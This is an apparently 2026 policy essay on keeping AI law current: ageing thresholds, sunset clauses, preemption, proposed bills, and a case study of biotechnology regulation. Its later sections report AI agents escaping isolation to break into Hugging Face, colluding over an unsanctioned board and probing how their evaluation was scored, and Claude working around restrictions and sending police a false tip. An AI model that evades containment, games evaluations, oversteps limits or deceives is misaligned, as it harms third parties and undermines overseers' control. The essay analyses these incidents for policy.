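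The cost threshold had a separate flaw that DeepSeek did not expose. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition every year from 2027, with a new board's approval. But according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the agency could have changed only the computation threshold, while the $100 million cost threshold would have risen with inflation. If 10^26 operations cost $150 million one year and $75 million two years later, the law would no longer cover a model of that size, even though the model would be no safer. Lowering the computation threshold would not bring it back under the law because it would still cost too little.

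If the threshold was meant to spare developers with small budgets, it worked as intended by excluding a run like V3's, but if it was meant to identify models capable of causing a disaster, it could miss them. SB 53 partly separates these aims by using computation to identify frontier models and company revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but it would still miss a model like V3.

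### Delegated definitions and scheduled reviews

Legislators can reduce the risk of outdated numbers by letting an agency set them. SB 1047 shows they have to delegate every number that matters. The agency also needs to act quickly, but ordinary American rulemaking requires public comment followed by a 30-day wait.

Officials can sometimes move faster. America's 2022 limits on chip exports to China were badly drawn, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with them. In 2023 the Commerce Department banned the chip's sale there, and the rule took effect within a week. Such shortcuts can be challenged in court, and Congress may not want an agency to use them for ordinary companies.

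Delegation reduces predictability and accountability. A developer planning a training run that lasts months needs to know whether the law will cover the result. Voters cannot remove an agency's staff, and companies may find a small office easier to influence than a legislature. SB 1047 would have partly addressed these problems through its board, and the EU partly addresses them by letting Parliament and the governments block the Commission's changes.

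Better numbers may not be enough if companies adapt to each one. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, note that developers organise their work around public tests and safety audits, which makes those measures less reliable. They write that replacing each failed test helps but treats a general problem as a series of local ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, similarly expects companies to design systems to fit legal risk categories. Paz offers no data, but Nvidia's chips are a clear example of this behaviour.

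A law can also require officials to check periodically whether a rule still serves its purpose. American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, though Winter and Bullock report that they often work well in other countries. A review is more likely to matter if officials must look for harms the rule missed, because a rule that covers too little can look successful when officials only count the companies that comply. Winter and Bullock also recommend writing the purpose into the law to guide courts, but concede there is little evidence on how well such clauses work.

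### Repeal dates

A sunset clause sets a date when a law expires, so the law's defenders must win a vote to keep it rather than just block a repeal. It is the strongest remedy for lock-in, but it also puts good laws at risk.

Suppose a good law has a 90% chance of winning each renewal vote and a bad law has a 50% chance. After five votes, only 3% of bad laws survive, but 41% of good laws have also expired. The result also depends on who lobbies, since companies that dislike the law and companies that profit from it all know in advance when it will be most vulnerable. If lobbying raises the bad law's chance to 90%, renewal votes no longer separate good laws from bad. Congress has repeatedly extended its bans on internet taxes and on spaceflight safety rules, which suggests that a renewal vote can become routine.

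Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's delegated powers last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission reports on the powers before each renewal. Automatic renewal keeps the powers from lapsing through neglect or a deadlocked vote, but it puts much less pressure on anyone to check whether they still work than expiry by default would.

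A legislature can limit the danger of a failed renewal by choosing which parts of a law expire. If a threshold expires but the duty to report does not, a failed renewal could leave the definition to an agency rather than leave no law at all. An expiry date also suits a grant of immunity better than a safety duty, since the companies that benefit from immunity are usually organised enough to ask for an extension.

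### Companies instead of models

Another way to keep a definition current is to regulate developers as organisations. A company's name and accounts change more slowly than its models, and a duty to manage risk can cover research, internal use and testing as well as products. Critics say that rules aimed at models hold back useful applications and do little to prevent harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* summarises these criticisms and describes many of them as compelling.

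Lawmakers still have to decide which companies to cover, and revenue is also only a proxy for danger. A start-up with billions in investment and no product could train a dangerous model while staying below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, but it is easier to hide within a group of companies, and a large retailer that builds harmless recommendation software might exceed a spending threshold.

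Rules for the few large AI developers also don't cover harm that others cause. A small firm can adapt an open-weight model for fraud, and an employer can use ordinary software to discriminate. Regulating large developers suits the risks that arise while they build and test frontier models, but many other risks still need rules about uses.

### Planned adaptive regulation

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has worked on planned adaptive regulation, in which a law schedules its own revision and requires collecting the data that the revision will need. An AI law of this kind would name the harms to track, fund the tracking from the start, set a date for revising the rule, and give officials the legal power to change it.

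*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws on Wiener's work, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because information is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. For extreme risks, it also recommends scenario planning, because past data will not reveal a disaster that has never happened. It recommends combining prevention with preparations to cope with any harm that still occurs, because people can be expected to evade rules or turn against them.

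In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that the law should build the systems that produce rules, such as registration of frontier models and autonomous AI agents. A register would give officials a list of models and agents before they decided which to regulate, so they could revise a threshold using data instead of a guess.

The main drawback is the constant work for officials, who have to collect data, defend each change and withstand lobbying at every review. An agency with one full-time employee could not do it. Companies would also face changing rules, though a schedule reduces that burden because they can plan for a review every two years more easily than for an unexpected one.

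### When rigidity helps

Some critics would avoid this problem by writing fewer new laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking. Older general laws against fraud or negligence do not define AI, so changes in AI cannot make their definitions obsolete. But broad terms can also be poorly defined, as those in the law on computer access were, and general laws often apply only after someone has been harmed.

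The economists Stanley Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that lock-in should not count as inefficient if people chose as well as their information allowed. Pierson accepts that this may be a reasonable standard for policymakers, who cannot avoid errors that nobody could have foreseen. But legislators can foresee that a computing threshold will become outdated, even if they cannot foresee how, so they have less excuse for fixing one permanently.

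Lock-in can also protect good rules. In Pierson's example, a monarch accepts parliamentary control over taxes, and people invest more because they no longer expect the crown to seize their wealth. An AI engineer deciding whether to report a danger has a similar concern, since legal protection is worth little if the next government can easily remove it. Biden created his reporting requirement by executive order, which was quick to adopt but also easy to revoke. A statute would have been harder to pass, but Trump could not have ended it alone.

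## Biotechnology: a first framework that outlived its assumptions

Genetic engineering has a long enough legal history to test the claim that early laws become locked in. American scientists drew up the first laboratory limits in the mid-1970s, the United States adopted a general framework in 1986, and the European Community adopted its own in 1990. Since then, gene editing has given researchers a very different way to alter plants. The agency that set the laboratory limits loosened most of them within about five years, but in 2026 the definitions in the two frameworks still determined which plants officials reviewed.

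### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some researchers wanted to give it genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals, and nobody knew whether such a bacterium could escape and spread.

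In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The committee acknowledged that the danger was only potential, since hardly any data existed. Researchers apparently complied, though they had no legal duty to.

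The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975. The 1974 letter had called for the meeting, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The roughly 150 attendees, most of them molecular biologists, agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, modeled its June 1976 guidelines on their plan, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* (2018).

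### Graded containment

The NIH guidelines combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used host bacteria that would die if they got out.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside, so that air flows in and not out |
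| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, like those for the deadliest viruses |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12 |
| EK2 | A weakened strain in which at most 1 cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed |

Researchers could use weaker physical containment if they used stronger biological containment, and vice versa. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment.

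Evidence soon suggested that these levels were too strict. Researchers found that K-12 survived poorly in the human gut. In 1977 others discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein. NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely if ever became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest level in 1980, and soon exempted most of them.

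NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines quickly because they were conditions on its grants. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. If it had written the containment levels into a statute, each relaxation might have needed another vote. It also helped that the scientists whose work was restricted could run the experiments that tested whether the limits were needed.

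Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a government can start with strict limits and loosen them. It is much weaker evidence that a government can tighten them later, because nearly everyone in the field wanted the NIH revisions to loosen the limits.

### What the organizers left out

The organizers confined the conference to accidental hazards. David Baltimore, one of them, told participants at the start that biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes were outside its scope. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* deals with "potential biohazards" and notes that the new techniques had no practical applications yet, though its drafters expected important ones.

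Both weapons and commercial use were closer than the agenda implied. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time it was setting up a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened two months before NIH published its guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, so companies followed them voluntarily.

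The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. But it also defined the danger as organisms escaping from a laboratory, which was little help once people wanted to release them on purpose. In 1983 NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The federal government needed to decide who was responsible for engineered organisms outdoors.

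### Two definitions of the problem

The White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986. It used existing laws and assigned pesticides to EPA, food to the Food and Drug Administration, and plant health to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate a product by its characteristics and risks, regardless of the process used to make it.

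USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote its rules for engineered organisms in 1987 under 1912 and 1957 laws against plant pests, organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), APHIS regulates an engineered organism if the source of its new DNA, the organism that received the DNA, or whatever carried the DNA between them is a plant pest. It can also regulate an engineered organism that it has reason to believe is a plant pest.

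That test caught nearly all the engineered crops of the time because scientists often inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and most switched the new gene on with a piece of DNA from a plant virus. So APHIS reviewed weedkiller-tolerant soybeans as possible plant pests, although nobody expected them to attack other plants.

The European Community regulated organisms according to how they were made. Its two 1990 directives, one on modified microbes in contained facilities and one on releases into the environment, covered organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. They exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A 2001 directive replaced the one on releases but kept the definition and the exemption.

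The two definitions led to opposite results for plants made with later techniques.

| Plant | United States, under the 1987 test | EU, under the 2001 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a gene inserted by *Agrobacterium* | Regulated | Regulated |
| Carries a gene from another plant, inserted without any pest DNA | Usually not regulated | Regulated |
| Has one small change made by gene editing | Usually not regulated | Regulated, as the EU's top court ruled in 2018 |
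| Has many random changes caused by radiation | Not regulated | Exempt |

### Gene editing in the United States

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then deletes or changes a few nucleotides as it repairs the cut. The finished plant need not contain any DNA from a pest. Developers who thought their plant fell outside the rules could ask APHIS through its "Am I Regulated?" inquiry.

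The gap existed before CRISPR. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn company Scotts that it would not regulate a weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass, because Scotts had shot the genes into the grass on metal particles and used no pest DNA. If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to insert the same genes, the grass would have been a regulated article. The framework was meant to judge products, but the outcome depended on a detail of how they were made. In 2016 APHIS gave a similar answer about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited with CRISPR to resist browning.

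APHIS amended its rules six times between 1988 and 2005 but did not rewrite them until May 2020. The new version, the SECURE rule, exempted plants that conventional breeders could have produced and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. APHIS screened the others for pest risk, taking about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight. Grain merchants worried that the lack of transparency would disrupt trade.

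On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck the rule down. The court found that APHIS had not addressed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for conventional breeding, according to Beveridge & Diamond. At least 99 plants that APHIS had already exempted kept their status. The pre-2020 rules applied again to new plants, and APHIS restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

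Replacing those rules has been slow. The three agencies did not release an updated Coordinated Framework in December 2024 as planned, Bergeson & Campbell noted, so the 2017 version remained the latest. In May 2026 USDA conceded that its rules reflect few of the advances made since the late 1980s, and asked the public whether it should still treat engineered organisms differently. *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that an interim rule reached the White House for review on June 8. The rule would exempt products that APHIS had already cleared and plants and microbes that EPA regulates.

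APHIS was still using the old petition route on November 9, when it announced a request to clear an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). Congress may add a new office before it changes the test. The farm bill that the House passed in April, 224 to 200, would create an Office of Biotechnology Policy (AgTechNavigator, 2026, *Farm Bill heads to Senate without pesticide provision, following bipartisan backlash*).

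### The European ruling and the 2026 reform

In Europe, the dispute was over whether gene editing counted as one of the exempt mutation methods. Before 2018 some national authorities had allowed field trials of edited plants outside the rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). A French farmers' union and other groups took the question to court, and on July 25, 2018 the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. Breeders could still use radiation to cause random mutations under the exemption, but a plant with a single chosen change needed full GMO authorisation.

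In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the GMO rules did not suit gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), the regulation that followed, gives as the main reasons that the required risk assessments could be out of proportion to the danger and that laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. An AI law based on training computation has a similar weakness, since officials cannot easily work out from a finished model how much computation was used to train it.

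Meunier (2026), writing for the French watchdog Inf'OGM, disagrees that the old rules were unworkable. After the ruling, national authorities cancelled the wrongly exempted trials or brought them into compliance, which Meunier takes as a sign that regulation was feasible. This is fair evidence for trials whose locations officials know, but it doesn't show that inspectors could enforce the rules on undeclared shipments of imported grain.

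The new regulation sorts edited plants by their final DNA. A plant falls into category 1, and is exempt from the GMO rules, if its changes are of a kind that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutations, each insertion or substitution may involve at most 20 nucleotides, though a deletion can be any size, and no protein-coding sequence may have more than three changes. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes per copy of its basic genome, so wheat, with six copies, could have 120. Plants altered to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide go into category 2, however small the change. They join the more heavily altered plants there, and all of them still need authorisation.

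Much of the old law remains in force. The regulation covers only plants, and only those that contain no genes from species they could not cross with. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), national governments may still ban the growing of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category. A category 1 plant can therefore be barred from an organic farm because of how it was made, even if it has the same DNA as a conventional plant.

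The European Commission says the regulation took effect on July 16, 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling and 38 years after the first directives. Until then, the older GMO rules continue to apply.

### Why the limits moved and the definitions stayed

The contrast fits the lock-in argument fairly well. The NIH levels were settings on a scale, and changing one did not disturb anybody's business. European organic certification, seed labels and national bans all depend on the definition of a GMO, so people who had built their practices around the process test had something to lose from the reform. The reformers accommodated them by leaving the organic ban in place. Exempting edited plants still took a new law, because the EU's list of exempt methods was part of the legislation.

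Persistence alone does not prove lock-in, however. Many Europeans disliked genetically modified food for their own reasons, and a law that defined it differently might have lasted just as long. Public preference is a weaker explanation in the American case, because the Trump administration in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2022 both ordered agencies to modernise their biotechnology rules, yet the 1987 test was still in use in late 2026. But the immediate cause of the test's survival was a court's finding that APHIS had reasoned badly in its replacement rule. A better-argued rule might have survived, so some of the delay is due to ordinary error.

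The two cases also bear on whether a law that covers too much gets corrected sooner than one that covers too little. Breeders covered by the EU law had good reason to lobby for relief, and they got it, but only after eight years. In the United States, firms whose products fell outside the rules did not ask APHIS to close the gap, and in 2020 the agency made much of it an official exemption.

The damage done by either definition is harder to estimate. The American inquiry process let many developers proceed, and nobody can count the plants that European breeders never tried to make. USDA says that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct risk from engineered plants. If so, both governments were too strict for a long time. But that statement comes from a request for deregulation ideas and is based on plants that had been through review.

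### The defence of each framework

The strength of the American framework was speed, because three agencies with existing staff and legal powers could start work in 1986 and 1987 without waiting for Congress. It also sensibly put the burden of evidence on developers, who must show that a plant poses no pest risk if they want APHIS to stop regulating it. EPA never had that advantage with chemicals already on the market.

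The framework's weakness was that old laws cover only the harms they were written to address. Once APHIS finds that a plant is not a pest, it must stop regulating it under the plant-pest provisions, even if farmers' use of the plant could breed weeds that resist weedkiller. The agency has separate authority over harmful weeds but left it out of the 2020 rule. The groups that sued in California argued that the rule had to include it, but the court held that the statute leaves the choice to the agency, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The framework also has no clear place for gene drives, which are engineered to spread a trait through a wild population.

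Defenders of the European approach can argue that a process test doesn't require forecasting which hazards will appear. A developer always knows whether it has altered an organism's genes, so the rule is simple to apply and covers techniques nobody has invented yet. On that view, the law worked as intended in the 2018 ruling, which held a new technique to cautious rules until evidence accumulated. Critics can object that the law offered no quick way to act on that evidence once it came in.

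The 2026 regulation partly deals with that. By July 2028, the Commission must set up a programme to monitor the regulation's effects. It must report on the regulation three to seven years after the first decision under the main provisions, and carry out a full evaluation two or three years after that report. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation could be as late as 2038. Gene editing went from a laboratory discovery to a court case in less time, so the limit of 20 nucleotides may well look arbitrary before anyone formally reviews it.

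### Limits of the comparison with AI

The 1975 Asilomar conference, which some people propose as a model for AI, took place in unusual circumstances. The roughly 150 scientists there could speak for most of the laboratories doing recombinant DNA research, few of them had a product to sell, and NIH could enforce their agreement by threatening to withhold grants. Frontier AI developers are companies with investors and rivals abroad, and no single funder can make them comply.

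Biotechnology also spread slowly. A new crop needs years of field trials and seed production, so a poor definition could be a nuisance for some time before it became dangerous. AI developers change their models almost monthly, so a mistaken definition would probably start to matter much sooner, and a legislature would need to correct it faster than Europe did.

Containment is the largest difference between the two cases. Scientists could answer the main question about recombinant bacteria by experimenting behind the barriers they were evaluating. Some dangers of AI can be studied that way, but others depend on how millions of people use a product. The barriers around AI are also less reliable, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. NIH could require a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve its new DNA outside the laboratory, but nobody can yet give a comparable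 figure for an AI agent.

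## A worked order of regulation for a legislature in December 2026

Changing the biotechnology definitions took decades because breeders, farmers and officials had built their work around them. Congress has not yet passed comparable definitions for AI, so the members who take office in January 2027 can still choose them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, predicts that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change them then.

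### What the current proposals put first

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after their draft with the three-year preemption, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill puts first the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given weapons help that is not publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition excludes discrimination, job loss and most fraud.

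The bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use every three months |
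| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | Accept assessment by a licensed organisation at least every six months |

A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to reach the higher tiers, so a start-up with no sales could escape the heavier duties, as it could under California's law.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that agents in a hacking test were doing roughly what it had asked.

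The standard for the six-monthly assessments is weaker. Assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $100 billion. An assessor who estimates a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model. One who estimates a 5% chance would calculate a loss of $500 billion and fail it. Experts' probability estimates differ by more than that, so the result could depend on which assessor the company hired. Assessors could report more reliably on whether a model passed specified tests.

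Under the bill, if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could use other powers to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The suspension power is less predictable than a trigger rule because the bill lets the Secretary decide what evidence is enough.

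The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would regulate models before release. It names a wider set of risks, including those to civil liberties and labour markets. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test models above the same computing threshold, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused.

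Descriptions of the bill's central rule differ. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that nobody could release a model until it met safety criteria, which would make the bill a licensing law. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, describes a duty to disclose information before release. The department would use that information to advise Congress, so the bill would mainly be a way to gather evidence. The sponsors should clarify which description is correct before anyone decides where the bill belongs in the order of regulation.

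Other proposals start elsewhere.

| Proposal | Risk it puts first | Instrument | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm from the most advanced systems | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their models; emergency orders | Homeland Security |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Hazard levels with required safeguards; examiners inside companies | Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies |
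| H.R. 9363 | None in particular | A new government centre for AI security | Commerce |

The first of these came from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, days after OpenAI disclosed the July escape (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a policy outline rather than a bill, and compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days to open its centre. On November 19, three House members released another outline, for "sweeping" safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

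Congress could also leave the matter to a voluntary agreement. In October the White House and some leading developers published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. One of them, as the Clinton administration's promise on privacy suggests, is how anyone would decide that self-regulation had failed.

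### Preemption as a choice about order

Preemption affects the order of regulation, because it determines whether states can keep experimenting while Congress learns. People usually argue about it only in terms of federal power or compliance costs.

The White House wants early preemption of state rules on AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumers and children. Representative Scott Peters similarly prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument is persuasive for frontier models, since a company can hardly train a separate model for each state.

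So far, California, New York and Illinois have frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed mostly required what companies already did. Because the laws are similar, Congress will learn less from them than the phrase "laboratories of democracy" implies. But New York's approach does differ from California's in its shorter reporting deadline and its power to write rules. If Congress preempted these laws early in 2027, it would end the comparison as the first results began to arrive.

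Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state rules on AI development in general, but only for three years. Their July bill would block state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts this narrowing as an improvement. But the July bill's block has no end date, so a mistake in those areas would last until Congress corrected it.

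The July bill also sets no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the new federal office would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The preemption clause bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", which might spare existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of all three states as the clause's targets. If courts read the clause that way, developers might have no duty to report most incidents to any American government for up to six months.

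States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. A state could arguably still forbid the release of a dangerous model, since a ban is not a transparency, auditing or reporting rule. But it could not require the tests or disclosures that would show whether a developer had broken the ban.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by ending each state duty only when the equivalent federal one is working, and by adding an expiry date. Alternatively, it could make the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, which would let states keep experimenting but give companies less uniform rules. A commentary from LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it. It said a version with narrower preemption and somewhat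 stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

Preemption is also what the industry most wants from Congress, so legislators who grant it in exchange for reporting duties will have little left to offer when they want binding limits. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says he thinks a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. Conservatives may block a trade of preemption for reporting duties anyway. Representative Chip Roy called preemption in the June draft a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

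### How the evidence of 2026 should move the ranking

When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2025, experts disagreed about whether loss of control was even plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

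That is less alarming than a bid for power, and the agents were being tested on their hacking skill. But OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and developers rely on isolation as the safeguard when they test dangerous abilities.

Suppose a legislator had put the chance of a serious loss of control within ten years at 20%, and thinks the break-in was twice as likely to happen if that danger is real than if it isn't. The legislator's estimate should rise to about 33%. A sceptic who started at 1% should move only to about 2%. Both should worry more after the incident, but it does little to settle their disagreement.

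Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a milder pattern. Anthropic's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government agencies' sites, and had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

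These incidents happened during testing or internal use, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed them. They also show why a duty to monitor should come before a duty to report. A 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, so it does not shorten the weeks an incident can go unnoticed.

The evidence on cyberattacks, by contrast, covers a large number of cases. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

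The bottleneck is repairing software flaws after they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cited a count of Anthropic's public ledger in which 217 of the 5,083 flaws reported to software maintainers, about 4%, were marked as fixed. Limiting what models can find would also hamper defenders, so paying for repairs may reduce harm more than such limits would. The June draft would have funded grants to developers of critical open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the July bill leaves out the grants.

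Cyberattacks should therefore move up the list, starting with repair. Loss of control should move up too, mainly because legislators can now base a rule on real events. The case for monitoring agents during tests no longer depends on estimates of extinction risk.

A year of hacking stories will draw attention to hacking, but these incidents are not evidence about biological weapons. The absence of a biological attack is also only weak evidence about whether models could help with one. Biological weapons should therefore keep their place in the order, as should fraud, discrimination and harm to minors, which the incidents don't bear on either.

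### Enforcing existing law first

Some argue that Congress should pass nothing new until officials have used the laws they already have. Rinehart's count of more than 500 existing federal documents on AI supports this view, and so do the California attorney general's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI, neither of which had to wait for a new definition of an AI incident. A court case also tests a rule against real facts, and if the government loses, legislators learn which power is missing. The preemption clause in H.R. 9925 leaves general laws of this kind in place.

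Existing law handles near misses poorly because most of it responds to injury or deception. Nobody was hurt in July, and a deception claim depends on what the company promised the public. A developer that promised less would therefore be safer from lawsuits.

This weakness is a reason to pass an information law alongside enforcement. Once a company has to publish a safety framework, officials have a specific statement to hold it to. Enforcement also needs money, because state and federal lawyers who take on AI developers need technical staff as much as a new agency would. Congress could fund that work in an ordinary spending bill without settling the disputes about frontier models.

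### Two sequences built on the same evidence

The evidence supports at least two reasonable orders of work. Both assume that an AI bill becomes law in 2027.

| When | Evidence first | Limits first |
|---|---|---|
| On passage | Fund testers and enforcement; protect whistleblowers; require monitoring of agents in tests | The same, plus a provisional ban on publishing the parameters of models that give novices serious weapons help |
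| Six months later | Federal incident reporting starts, and the matching state duties end | Officials publish hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires |
| 2028 | First audits; officials run second tests on models that developers flag | Examiners start work inside the largest developers; officials loosen or tighten limits as results arrive |
| 2029 | Binding limits start for any model that meets a trigger | Incident reports and audits extend to smaller developers |
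| 2030 | Congress votes on whether to keep preemption | The same vote, and the provisional ban ends unless Congress renews it |

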